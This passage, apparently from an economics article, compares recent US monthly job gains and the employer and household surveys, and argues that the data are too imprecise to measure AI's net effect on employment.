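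Job growth had also weakened since The Economist published its estimate. The article opened with a gain of 162,000 jobs in August, but from September through November employers added an average of only 47,000 a month. They added 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October, then cut 6,000 in November.

National totals are too imprecise to show whether AI has added or removed a few hundred thousand jobs. The survey of employers found a gain of about 800,000 jobs over the year to October, an average of 67,000 a month. The survey of households found that the number of people employed fell slightly over nearly the same period. The surveys define employment differently, and one person can hold two jobs, but the difference between their results is larger than The Economist's estimate of AI's net effect.
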